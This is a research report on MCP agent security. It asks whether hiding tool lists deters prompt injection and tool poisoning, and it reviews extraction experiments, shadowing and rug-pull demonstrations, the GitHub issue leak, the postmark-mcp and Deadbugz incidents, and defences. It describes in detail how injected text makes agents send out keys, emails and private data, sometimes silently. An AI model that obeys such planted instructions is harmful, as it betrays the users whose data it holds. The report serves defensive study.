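1. Keep outside content separate from instructions, so that text from a web page cannot decide which tool runs next.
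2. Give each tool only the access it needs, and ask for consent before sensitive calls.
3. Watch the order of calls, since a web fetch followed by a file read and an outgoing message is suspicious even if each call looks normal.

None of these involves hiding tool definitions, and the third works better when the definitions are clear, because a monitor has to know what each tool does. Consent is not fully reliable, because many users let their agent run every tool without asking them. The researchers put the share at about 20% among newcomers and over 40% among experienced users.

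### The hijacked agent already has the list

The census shows how much a reader can learn from tool definitions, but the attack the researchers study doesn't require the attacker to read any. They assume the attacker doesn't know which tools the victim has connected. When an agent reads the text the attacker has planted, the model already has the definitions of its available tools. The attacker can therefore use that text to specify a kind of data and a way to send it out, and the model can pick the tools.

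Requiring a login for the tool list would not stop this attack. The victim's own client has the login, so the model still receives the list, and the attacker's text arrives through a web page or an email without the attacker ever contacting the servers. Hiding the list still makes sense against strangers who want to call a server's tools directly, as in the surveys of exposed servers, but it does little to protect a user whose agent reads hostile text.

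Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They treat advanced prompt injections as a kind of malware with seven stages. Reconnaissance is the third stage instead of the first, after the planted text has reached the model and overcome its safety training. The injected prompt then uses the model to find out which files, tools and other agents are available. This can work even if the attacker doesn't know what application will read the text. A single poisoned page can also reach every user whose agent opens it, so the attacker doesn't need to find victims with the right tools beforehand.

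Brodt and colleagues have little evidence for this stage, however. They analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found reconnaissance of this kind in only one, a demonstration from August 2024. They describe the stage as optional because many attackers plan every step in advance for a particular product. Many of the targets were widely available products, such as Slack AI and GitHub Copilot, which an attacker can study by signing up. Hiding a company's private tool list would not have stopped this preparation.

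An agent that a company has built for itself is harder for attackers to prepare for, since outsiders have no copy to study. Without the tool list, an attacker would have to rely on the model to find the right tools, and the model might choose badly or refuse. Knowing the tools in advance could allow more precise instructions, and experiments have measured how much this helps. The attacker also has to get those instructions to the agent. The agent cannot help with that, but a tool list that mentions a support inbox or a public forum could show where to place them.

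An attacker can also use one successful injection to gather information for the next. The first chain on *The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain* steals the user's MCP configuration file, which records the servers the user has connected. Beretta and colleagues got similar information from GitHub Copilot with a poisoned tool that made the model list its other tools. In both cases the victim's agent disclosed the information, so access controls on the servers' own lists would not have prevented the leak.

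*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article with the same title for the policy website Lawfare, lists "constraining reconnaissance" among the ways to stop such an attack after the injection has succeeded. According to the article, this stage relies on the model's ability to reason about its context. One way to constrain it is to put fewer tools there. If an agent has no file-reading or email tools while it browses the web, instructions on a hostile page cannot make it use them, even if the attacker knows that the company has such tools elsewhere.

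## Experiments on how much tool knowledge helps an attacker

A hijacked agent already has its own tool list, so an attacker may gain little by reading the list beforehand. Researchers can measure the gain by running the same attack with and without knowledge of the target's tools. The experiments closest to this comparison mostly find a small advantage, and some find none.

### Copying a database by asking questions

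*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. The attacker wants to copy the data behind one tool, such as a collection of medical consultations, but can only question the agent and read its answers. This breaks no access control, because the agent is allowed to use any of the records in an answer. The attack harms the data's owner, who paid to collect it and may now face a competitor with a copy.

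An agent with several similar tools may answer from the wrong one, so it helps an attacker to know how the target tool differs from the others. Zang and colleagues tested two attackers who both knew roughly what the target tool did. One also had short, real descriptions of the agent's other tools, without their names or inputs. The other used a language model to invent five plausible descriptions instead.

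The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools: the target, two related tools and seven unrelated ones. The researchers repeated the attack on six datasets, covering medicine, finance, marketing emails, Pokémon, law and gender bias in search results. They took 200 records from each and allowed the attacker 200 questions.

| Average over six datasets | With real descriptions | With invented descriptions | Difference in percentage points |
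|---|---|---|---|
| Records recovered | 74.3% | 66.3% | 8.0 |
| Match in wording | 83.2% | 76.7% | 6.5 |
| Match in meaning | 90.2% | 85.5% | 4.7 |
| Overall score | 76.0% | 69.5% | 6.5 |

The first row is the share of the 200 records that the attacker recovered. The next two rows show how closely the recovered records matched the originals. The overall score pairs each original with at most one recovered record, so missing records, duplicates and irrelevant material all lower it.

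The real descriptions helped the attacker recover about 16 more records out of 200. They raised the overall score by 4.5 to 8.5 points for each of the three kinds of tool in the study (document retrieval, databases and search engines). The advantage therefore seems real, but it is small compared with the effect of the attacker's method. With the real descriptions, the best of the six rival methods recovered 47.0% of the records, 19 points less than the new method recovered without them.

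Some of this recovery would happen without an attack. When Zang and colleagues asked the agent 200 expert-level medical questions without trying to extract records, its answers covered 41% of the medical records. The two attackers recovered 82% and 74% of the same records.

### Why invented descriptions work nearly as well

In a further test on the medical, email and law data, the researchers removed the step that works out what is distinctive about the target tool, and the overall score fell to 38%. With the step, it was 68% using invented descriptions of the other tools and 75% using real ones. An attacker who had never seen the other tools' descriptions could therefore get about four fifths of the step's benefit.

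This is probably because an ordinary agent's tools are easy to guess. An agent that can search case law may well have a tool for searching statutes. The quality of the guesses made little difference. Zang and colleagues had five different models write the substitutes, and average recovery stayed between 62% and 67%. Using more than about five substitutes helped little. The tools of a company with unusual internal systems would be harder to guess, so real descriptions might help an attacker more there.

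The target tool's own description mattered more than the others. The researchers degraded the attackers' copies of the descriptions by shortening them to a sentence or a phrase, or by deleting or replacing 30% of the words. One attacker had real descriptions of every tool, while another had the target's real description and invented substitutes for the rest. At worst, degradation cut the first attacker's recovery from 71.7% to 53.0% and the second's from 65.3% to 52.3%, leaving the first with almost no lead over the second.

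An owner who wants to hinder this attack should therefore first check what the public can read about the valuable tool. However, this is often the tool the owner most wants to advertise. For example, a medical advice service cannot easily hide that it gives medical advice.

Both attackers in the experiment knew that the target tool existed, so the results do not show how an attacker without that knowledge would do. The better-informed attacker also did not have the full tool list, which would include names and input schemas. Those details matter little to an attacker who talks to an agent in ordinary language, but one who calls a server's tools directly needs them. The 8-point gain is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the open servers that the internet scans found.

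### Competing to be the agent's choice

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a seller in a tool marketplace could rewrite a tool's name and description so that agents choose it over equivalent tools. The experiments covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and language detection, with five tools and 100 user requests per task. Agents chose an unmodified tool for about 20% of the requests, the rate expected by chance.

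The seller's rewritten tool won about 80% of the time when the seller could read the rival tools' definitions and a sample of user requests, and about 60% of the time when the seller could read neither. The seller therefore got two thirds of the possible gain with no knowledge of the competition. The remaining 20 points cannot all be attributed to tool knowledge, because the uninformed seller also lacked the user requests. Sneh and colleagues describe the benefits of having more requests and more tools as modest but consistent. Only one of the six models in the main experiment, from DeepSeek, reached 80%, so these figures probably describe the most susceptible model.

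In a simpler attack that required no knowledge of competing tools, the researchers added the same boast to every target tool's description. This worked better than the tailored rewriting on five of the six models. But when the agent first paraphrased every description in neutral language, the tailored rewriting did better on all six. Knowing the competing tools may therefore help more against a defended agent, though the tailored attack also benefited from ten rounds of trial and error.

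### Prompt injections that name the tools

Prompt injection researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the application, while *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) lets the attacker inspect the agent's public tool interface. Comparing the two kinds of attacker requires tests that use the same agent and tasks for both.

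*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used set of simulated tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It also included an early test of attacker knowledge, which varied whether an injection correctly named the user and the model, GPT-4o. The injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases with no names and 47.7% with both correct names. Success fell to about 23% when either name was wrong.

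*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeats this test on different attacks. Correct names raised success by 4.1%, and wrong names lowered it slightly. Neither experiment varied knowledge of tools, but they show that hiding a fact can hurt attackers who guess wrongly. However, an attacker who is unsure of the name can leave it out and lose very little.

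Later studies provide some evidence on whether naming tools helps an attacker. Researchers testing defences on AgentDojo often try both a generic injection and one that names the tools the agent should call. Their results for undefended agents allow a rough comparison of the two. The figures below come from *IPIGuard* (2025) and *AttriGuard* (2026).

| Study | Model | Generic injection | Injection that names tools |
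|---|---|---|---|
| *IPIGuard* | GPT-4o mini | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% | 18.8% |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3 8B, banking and Slack only | 10.9% | 17.1% |

Naming the tools helped the attacker on only one of the four models, Llama 3 8B. A capable model can usually work out which tool fits an instruction, so the names add little. Llama 3 8B is small and weak, and in the other two settings it often failed at the malicious task even when the researchers gave it the task directly as the user. Such a model may benefit from being told which tool to use. If so, the names should matter less as models improve, though one small model is limited evidence for a trend.

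It is harder to explain why injections that named tools did so much worse on GPT-4o mini. A more specific injection may look more suspicious. Similarly, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that a more forceful version of an injection did worse on some models on another benchmark. They suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore text that looks openly malicious.

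Neither *IPIGuard* nor *AttriGuard* presents this comparison as a test of attacker knowledge, so other differences between the two injections may explain part of the results. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. For an injection that names tools, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 36.3% success on Llama 3.3 70B, almost twice the figure in *AttriGuard*. One reason is that they average the four settings with equal weight. They also fixed bugs in AgentDojo, but this barely changed GPT-4o's result for this injection, from 34.2% to 34.3%.

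### Newer models and persistent attackers

Most of these injection results come from older models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the standard injection succeeded less than 10% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. In *GRAD* (2026), an undefended agent running on DeepSeek Flash followed the injected instructions in one of 70 attempts, although the model received them every time. When an attack almost always fails, 70 attempts are too few to show whether naming the tools would help the attacker.

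The extraction study is less exposed to this problem because its attacker asks what look like ordinary questions, which a model's training against injected commands does not stop. The attack remained effective when Zang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also extracted data from private agents they had built on three commercial platforms (GPTs, Coze and Dify). These agents used the researchers' own data and tools, so the results may differ for a company's working system.

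Real attackers can also try many times. *AttriGuard* tested 61 cases with up to 200 attempts at each, using a program that revised the injection after every failure. The attack success rate rose from zero to 82% against one defence on Gemini 2.5, and from 5% to 52% against another. Part of this increase came from a different kind of knowledge, because the program had a description of the defence and information about what the defence had blocked. Even so, the increases are far larger than any difference in the table above.

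A tool list may be less useful to an attacker who can try 200 times, since they may discover the tools by trial and error. But the list may also reduce the number of attempts they need, giving the agent's owner fewer chances to notice the attack. A useful experiment would have attackers with and without the list target the same defended agent, then compare how many attempts each needed.

### Whether an agent keeps its tools secret

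Withholding a tool list achieves little if the agent will disclose it. Studies of such disclosure usually focus on the system prompt, which is often next to the tool definitions in the model's context.

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) examined versions of ChatGPT that users had configured with their own instructions and files, and found that most revealed their system prompts almost completely, along with the uploaded files. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models tested. For most of them, the researchers checked whether different ways of asking produced similar text. This supports the result but doesn't prove it, because a model could produce the same false prompt repeatedly. The result also concerns instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about tool lists.

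Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. They tried to extract the system prompt and the descriptions and inputs of built-in tools from six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Their method recovered more hidden text than rival methods on 18 of the 25 combinations of agent and model. That figure compares methods and is not a count of the combinations that leaked. Every agent they tested with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4 disclosed some of its hidden text.

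Xie and colleagues used what they learned to tailor a second attack, which ran commands of their choice on all six agents. Tool descriptions can therefore be part of a successful attack, but the experiment did not measure how much they contributed, which would require the same attack to be attempted by someone who had not seen the descriptions.

The researchers did the first stage on their own copies of the agents, which an attacker cannot do with a company's private agent. But if customers can talk to the private agent, an attacker can pose as one and question it or watch what it does, as researchers did in MITRE's support-inbox case. An agent open only to staff is better protected, as long as outsiders cannot reach it through a web page or an email.

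An agent can disclose only the tool definitions it has received. A scoped tool list, which includes only the tools the caller may use, therefore limits the leak even if the model reveals everything in its context, whereas telling the model to keep its tools secret does not.

### When hiding the list is worth it

The value of hiding a list depends on how much the list helps and how often attackers get it anyway. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* when the attacker has the list and *r* when they do not, and that a share *q* of attackers obtain the list despite the owner's efforts. Hiding it then lowers the average success rate by:

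(1 − *q*) × (*p* − *r*)

In the extraction study, *p* − *r* is about 8 points if success means recovering a given record. If half of attackers could get the descriptions by questioning the agent, hiding them would cut recovery by only 4 points. If the agent always disclosed the descriptions, hiding them would have no effect, however useful they were.

The same study shows what other measures can do. Zang and colleagues tested an instruction in the system prompt telling the agent to refuse requests that seemed aimed at extracting data. Averaged over the medical, email and law data, the results were:

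| Protection | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Other tools' descriptions hidden | 66% |
| Agent told to refuse extraction | 54% |
| Both | 50% |

The instruction to refuse reduced recovery almost three times as much as hiding the descriptions. Recovery fell by about 7 points when the target tool took five inputs or had strict rules on their types, which is about as much as hiding the descriptions achieved. None of these measures stopped the attack, which still recovered half the records when both protections in the table were used.

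Data permissions limited the attacker more firmly. When the researchers restricted which records a user could reach, the attacker could not recover anything beyond that user's permissions. However, Zang and colleagues examined 4,626 tools from three collections and found that 56.2% lacked tool-level permissions.

These results favour leaving tool descriptions visible when an agent's tools are predictable. Hiding the other tools' descriptions gains a few points at best, and restricting the data can gain more. The case for scoping is stronger when an attacker could not easily guess a tool or its inputs, especially if callers can reach the server directly. The owner then has to keep the definitions from unauthorised callers and from the agents that serve those callers, because a model that has the definitions may reveal them.

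## Tool-poisoning incidents and what their authors had to know

Some poisoned tool definitions change how the model uses a legitimate tool from another server, so the attacker has to know something about that tool. The important questions in each public case are what the attacker needed to know about the victim's other tools, where they could find it, and whether a hidden or scoped tool list would have stopped them. Most of the cases are demonstrations by security companies. Only the postmark-mcp package of September 2025 is likely to have harmed real users.

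### Invariant Labs' demonstrations of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" and described two experiments with the code editor Cursor. Both used a malicious tool that supposedly added two numbers.

In the first experiment, the tool's description contained instructions to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and to put the contents of both into one of the tool's inputs. The model followed the instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key. The attacker only needed to know that Cursor can read files and where these two files usually are, which anyone can check on their own copy. They did not need to know about any other server's tools.

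The second experiment demonstrated *shadowing*, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. The researchers connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted server with an email tool. The adding tool's description now contained a false technical reason for sending every email to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, the model sent the message to the attacker and did not mention the change. The user did not have to run the adding tool. Shadowing is possible because the host gives one model the definitions from every connected server, and nothing stops one server's definitions from including claims about another server's tools.

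The poisoned description referred to the email tool by name. A malicious server can't simply request another server's tool list from the host, because the protocol keeps the connections separate. The attacker would have to query the trusted server directly, read its documentation, or guess. A name like `send_email` is easy to guess, but an unusual name on a private server would be harder to guess.

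A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied shadowing to an existing open-source server that connects an agent to a personal WhatsApp account. The malicious server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the malicious server replaced it with a poisoned one the second time the server started. Invariant Labs calls such a change after approval a *rug pull*.

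The new description named the WhatsApp server's tools for sending messages and listing chats. When the user sent a message, the model changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already loaded. The data left through WhatsApp, so the agent never had to call the malicious tool. The user could approve or reject the message, but to notice the attack they would have had to recognise that the phone number was wrong or scroll sideways to find the added text.

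The attacker could get the WhatsApp server's tool names from its public source code, so hiding the tool list would not have helped. Strangers normally can't request the list anyway, because users run the server themselves.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The original wording had failed, so the researchers had to make the message resemble the end of a record in the chat tool's output. This required knowing the exact output format. A tool list may not include that format, but an attacker can see it by running a copy of the server. Invariant Labs suspects that models give less weight to instructions in tool output than to those in tool descriptions, which would explain why this version was harder.

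### Descriptions that act before any tool is called

*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the model receives tool descriptions as soon as the client connects, so a malicious description can influence it before anyone calls a tool. The protocol relies on users consenting to each tool call, but the model may already be following the attacker's instructions by the time it asks for consent.

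In its example, a tool description contained false information about the user's operating system, which led the model to add an extra command whenever it ran something on the user's machine. The extra command let any account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. Claude Desktop was among the programs that followed the instruction. The attacker had to know that the agent could run commands, as coding agents commonly can, but not the name of the tool that ran them.

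A second demonstration, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), required even less knowledge. The poisoned description contained an instruction to send the attacker the whole conversation once the user typed a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could also make the trigger a type of data, such as an API key or an internal project name, to collect only valuable conversations. The attacker has to predict what users will type but doesn't need to know what other tools they have.

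These examples suggest that hiding tool names is a weak defence against shadowing. A poisoned description, like other injected text, can refer to "sending email" without naming a tool and leave the model to pick one. Exact names may still make the attack more reliable, but neither Invariant Labs nor Trail of Bits tested the same attack with and without them.

An attacker could also get the tool names from the victim's agent, as Elastic's researchers did with GitHub Copilot, and then use a rug pull to replace the original description with one written for those tools. Each step has worked separately in a demonstration.

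### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) placed malicious instructions in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) rather than in a tool description. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. They posted the issue on the public repository, where any GitHub user can post one.

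When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America. The researchers had created the repositories for this demonstration, which used Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

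The attacker had to know, or guess, that the user's agent could read both public issues and private repositories and could publish something. The official server is a public product, so anyone can learn what it does. The attacker didn't need to see the victim's tool list, so hiding it would have made no difference.

Limiting the agent's permissions would have worked better. If its credentials had covered only the public repository, it could not have read the private ones. Invariant Labs recommends this kind of limit and a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. It argues that GitHub could not fix the problem through server changes alone, because each tool had worked as intended.

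GitHub (2025) added a different protection in August, when its server began checking tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens and blocking any it found. This check does not hide any tools, and it seems unlikely to have stopped the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move house does not look like a credential.

### A counterfeit email server

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, an email service, maintains an official MCP server. Its code was public on GitHub and let an agent send emails, use templates and track campaigns (The Hacker News, 2025). A developer with no stated connection to Postmark copied the code and published a package under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, a registry of JavaScript software.

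The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package became malicious in this version. The developer removed it from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from machines where users had already installed it.

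The amount of harm is uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a little over 1,643 downloads in total before the package's removal. The two figures can both be correct only if most of the downloads happened in about a week. Koi also writes of emails leaking "for months", but the OSV entry appeared nine days after the malicious version. Some users probably had emails stolen, since the code worked and the package had users, but Koi's daily total is too speculative to rely on.

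This attack used software, not tool poisoning. The model called an email tool that appeared to work normally, but the theft happened in code the model never saw, so the emails would have leaked even if the model had ignored every malicious instruction.

The `postmark-mcp` attacker relied on *name imitation*, which means giving a malicious server or tool a name that people or models associate with a legitimate one. The attacker also used the official code, so they did not have to build a working product. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example aimed at the model, in which a malicious server's name suggests that it is PayPal's official one. For this, an attacker needs only the company's name and a rough idea of its service.

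Postmark could not have prevented the copying by hiding its server's tool list, because the code was already public. Keeping the code private would have made copying harder, but the attacker could still have written an email server and named it after Postmark. Users would also have had less opportunity to check the official server.

### A poisoning campaign in August 2026

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real attempt to spread a server with poisoned tool definitions. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, found that one GitHub account had submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and software projects in a little over an hour on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the malicious server to a project's MCP configuration, four referred to a hidden local program, and two were directory listings.

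The server offered tools for formatting and summarising text. They behaved normally for a client's first three calls, then the server began to return different definitions. These contained instructions to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and Kubernetes cluster configuration, and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change using harmless text and checked that the behaviour matched the server's public source code.

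When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, their recipients had closed 19, left four open, and merged none through GitHub's usual mechanism. Fogel identifies no victims. The campaign therefore shows that someone tried tool poisoning outside a laboratory, but not that it succeeded.

The attacker needed little information about particular victims, because developers' credentials are usually in standard places and most coding agents can read files. Fogel reports that the malicious text also included instructions about other tools, but does not name them. The campaign sent the same server to many projects, which suggests that the attacker relied on common features and had not studied each victim's tool list.

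Fogel also mentions another MCP package that Koi documented after `postmark-mcp`. It started as a working tool for running commands, and its developer added backdoors in a later update. Like `postmark-mcp`, it depended on users trusting software that had worked before.

### How strongly models rely on descriptions

In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured three ways a malicious tool's description can affect a legitimate tool. They tried each attack ten times per tool. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the attacker wanted.

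| Attack | Weather tool | Web-fetching tool | `search_servers` | `use_tool` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing the legitimate tool | 80% | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reusing its name and calling the original outdated | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Advertising the malicious tool as the best choice | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Reusing the legitimate tool's name worked in 35 of 40 attempts, and advertising the attacker's tool as the best choice worked in 29 of 40. An attacker needs to know the legitimate tool's exact name for the first attack but only its purpose for the second. These results are weak evidence that knowing the name helps, because the difference could easily be chance with so few attempts, and it may also be due to the claim that the original tool was outdated.

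They are better evidence that the agents of the time relied heavily on descriptions. But with ten attempts, a result of 80% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Guo and colleagues also summarise shadowing and advertising as succeeding over 70% of the time, which does not fit the 50% for `use_tool`.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested much newer models for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They combined 18 models with 12 setups for building agents and 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had a legitimate server with file and web-request tools, and a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions or output. They planted a secret in the agent's files and monitored a web address that stood in for the attacker's.

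The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests, with large differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker in 255 tests, about 3% of the valid total. In most of the other tests counted as successful, the agent made a harmful call but no data left the machine, often because the malicious server's tools were dummies that only recorded the call. A real attacker could have made those tools work, so the 3% figure understates the danger.

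The most successful scenarios named a legitimate tool, a destination for the data and a reason for sending it. This suggests that tool names are useful to an attacker, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not run the same scenarios without the names. Scenarios they classed as "semantic shadowing" succeeded in only 13.9% of tests.

Newer or larger models were not always safer. Anthropic's three newest models in the study stayed below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but Mistral's largest model did worse than a much smaller Mistral model, at 43.7% against 34.3%. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 353 tools from 45 real servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises the MCPTox results as showing that more capable models were often easier to exploit. Anthropic's newest models are an exception to that pattern.

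The low rates may also make the best models look safer than they are. The scenarios came from published techniques, which developers may have trained their models to resist, and the attacks did not adapt to each model. In *A2M*, Gao (2026) automatically refined a malicious tool's name and description, and agents running on GLM-4.6 then called the tool 93.6% of the time. The same text worked 63.6% of the time on four other models. Calling a malicious tool is an easier goal than stealing data, so these rates are not comparable with Shaikh and Montaruli's, but they show how much an attacker can gain by refining the text.

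### Defences that leave the list readable

**Pinning** protects against rug pulls. When a user approves a tool, the client stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the tool's definition. If a later definition has a different hash, the client can block the tool until the user approves the new version. Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and Pillar all recommend some form of this check. It could have caught the changed definitions in both the WhatsApp demonstration and the Deadbugz campaign.

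*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a program that requests tool lists once a day and compares their hashes with saved ones. The Deadbugz server counted each client's tool calls and changed its definitions only after three. A scanner that only requested the list would never make those calls, so it could keep receiving the harmless version while the user's agent received the malicious one. The agent's own client therefore needs to check every list it receives.

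Pinning a tool definition does not protect users if the definition was already malicious when they approved it, as Alfred and Bob acknowledge. It also would not have caught `postmark-mcp`, because only the code changed. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the server version as well, which would have kept existing users on the harmless version until they chose to update.

Signing lets a client check who published a definition and whether anyone has altered it since. An attacker can still sign a malicious definition with their own key but not with Postmark's, so signing can expose a counterfeit Postmark server if Postmark signs its definitions and the client knows which key to expect. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* recommends signing. A blog post, *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, proposes a specific scheme, but it is one person's idea and not part of the MCP standard.

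Signing a definition also does not prove that it matches the code. *Weighing the Envelope* describes a system called TRUSTDESC that ignores the developer's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. This could remove poisoned text, but the client would need access to the code, which companies that run remote servers often keep private.

Cursor's interface hid the malicious instructions in Invariant Labs' first demonstrations, and showing users the full tool descriptions would have exposed them. It would not have helped with the WhatsApp attack at approval, because the description was still harmless then. Users may also approve long descriptions without reading them. Trail of Bits warns that people often use AI for tasks they don't understand well, so they are poorly placed to spot a malicious change. Some attackers hide instructions in invisible characters, which a person would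 miss even with the full text on screen, but this technique failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

Rejecting duplicate names stops a malicious tool from taking a legitimate tool's exact name, but a slightly different name would get past the check. Pydantic AI, one of the 12 setups, already rejects duplicates and refused to load the malicious tools in the 14 of 45 scenarios that reused a legitimate name. Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded in 16.6% of tests, compared with 23% to 26% in nine other setups.

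**Scanning** looks for suspicious text in tool definitions. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced such a scanner ten days after the company's first demonstrations. Alfred and Bob report that their scanner caught all 20 poisoned tools they planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones, but they wrote the test for their own program. Shaikh and Montaruli's simpler scanner caught 20 of 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as telling the model to use it instead, so a scanner can't treat every reference to another tool as shadowing.

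Few developers have adopted these defences. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate protection against poisoned definitions in any of the 12 setups. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, maker of a popular agent framework, replied that its library is meant to pass on MCP data unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Trusting a server is reasonable if users can judge it before connecting, but a rug pull is designed to pass that inspection.

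### The cases compared

| Case | Demonstration or real attack | What the attacker needed to know about other tools | Where they could find it | Would a hidden or scoped list have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File theft in Cursor, April 2025 | Demonstration | That Cursor can read files | Cursor itself | No |
| Redirected emails in Cursor, April 2025 | Demonstration | The email tool's name and purpose | The trusted server's list or documentation, or a guess | Perhaps, if the server was private and the tool hard to guess |
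| WhatsApp theft by poisoned description, April 2025 | Demonstration | Two tool names and how to use the tools | Public source code | No |
| WhatsApp theft by message, April 2025 | Demonstration | The same, plus the format of the chat tool's output | Public source code or a test copy | No |
| Trail of Bits' altered commands | Demonstration | That the agent can run commands | Common knowledge about coding agents | No |
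| Trail of Bits' conversation theft, April 2025 | Demonstration | Nothing | Not needed | No |
| GitHub data leak, May 2025 | Demonstration | That the agent could read private repositories and publish text | GitHub's public server | No, but narrower permissions could have |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | Real attack, probably with victims | The official server's name and code | GitHub | No |
| Deadbugz, August 2026 | Real attack, no known victims | That agents can read files; possibly some common tools | Common knowledge about coding agents | Very unlikely |

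## Agent Cards in the A2A protocol and selective disclosure

Agents can delegate work to other agents as well as call tools, and an agent that accepts work from outsiders has to advertise what it can do. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for such delegation, agents do this with a document called an *Agent Card*. The A2A project warns that cards can contain sensitive information, and two engineers at Cisco have proposed a cryptographic way to reveal only part of a card.

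Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), however, Rijo counted only five of 22 AI firms using it in November. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP, in August, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

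### What a card contains

specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the fields. The main ones are:

- **Identity:** a name, a description and a version number, and optionally the company that runs the agent.
- **Address:** one or more web addresses for requests, each with its message format and protocol version.
- **Capabilities:** optional protocol features that the agent supports, such as sending updates while it works.
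- **Skills:** an identifier, name, description and tags for each kind of task, often with example requests.
- **Login methods:** optionally, the ways in which a caller can prove its identity.
- **Signatures:** optionally, one or more digital signatures.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card for a route-planning agent with two skills, finding a driving route and drawing a custom map. One example request for the first skill is an ordinary sentence, but another is structured data with coordinates and a list of things to avoid, which reveals the input format much as an input schema would.

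A card usually reveals less technical detail than an MCP tool list. The protocol's designers wanted agents to cooperate without seeing each other's tools, so the sample card doesn't list which map database the agent uses. The missing detail may not hinder an attacker much, since callers can make requests in ordinary language.

The client agent's model may also read the card, which creates a risk similar to tool poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists both exposed sensitive metadata and malicious text in a card as dangers.

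### Why the card comes before trust

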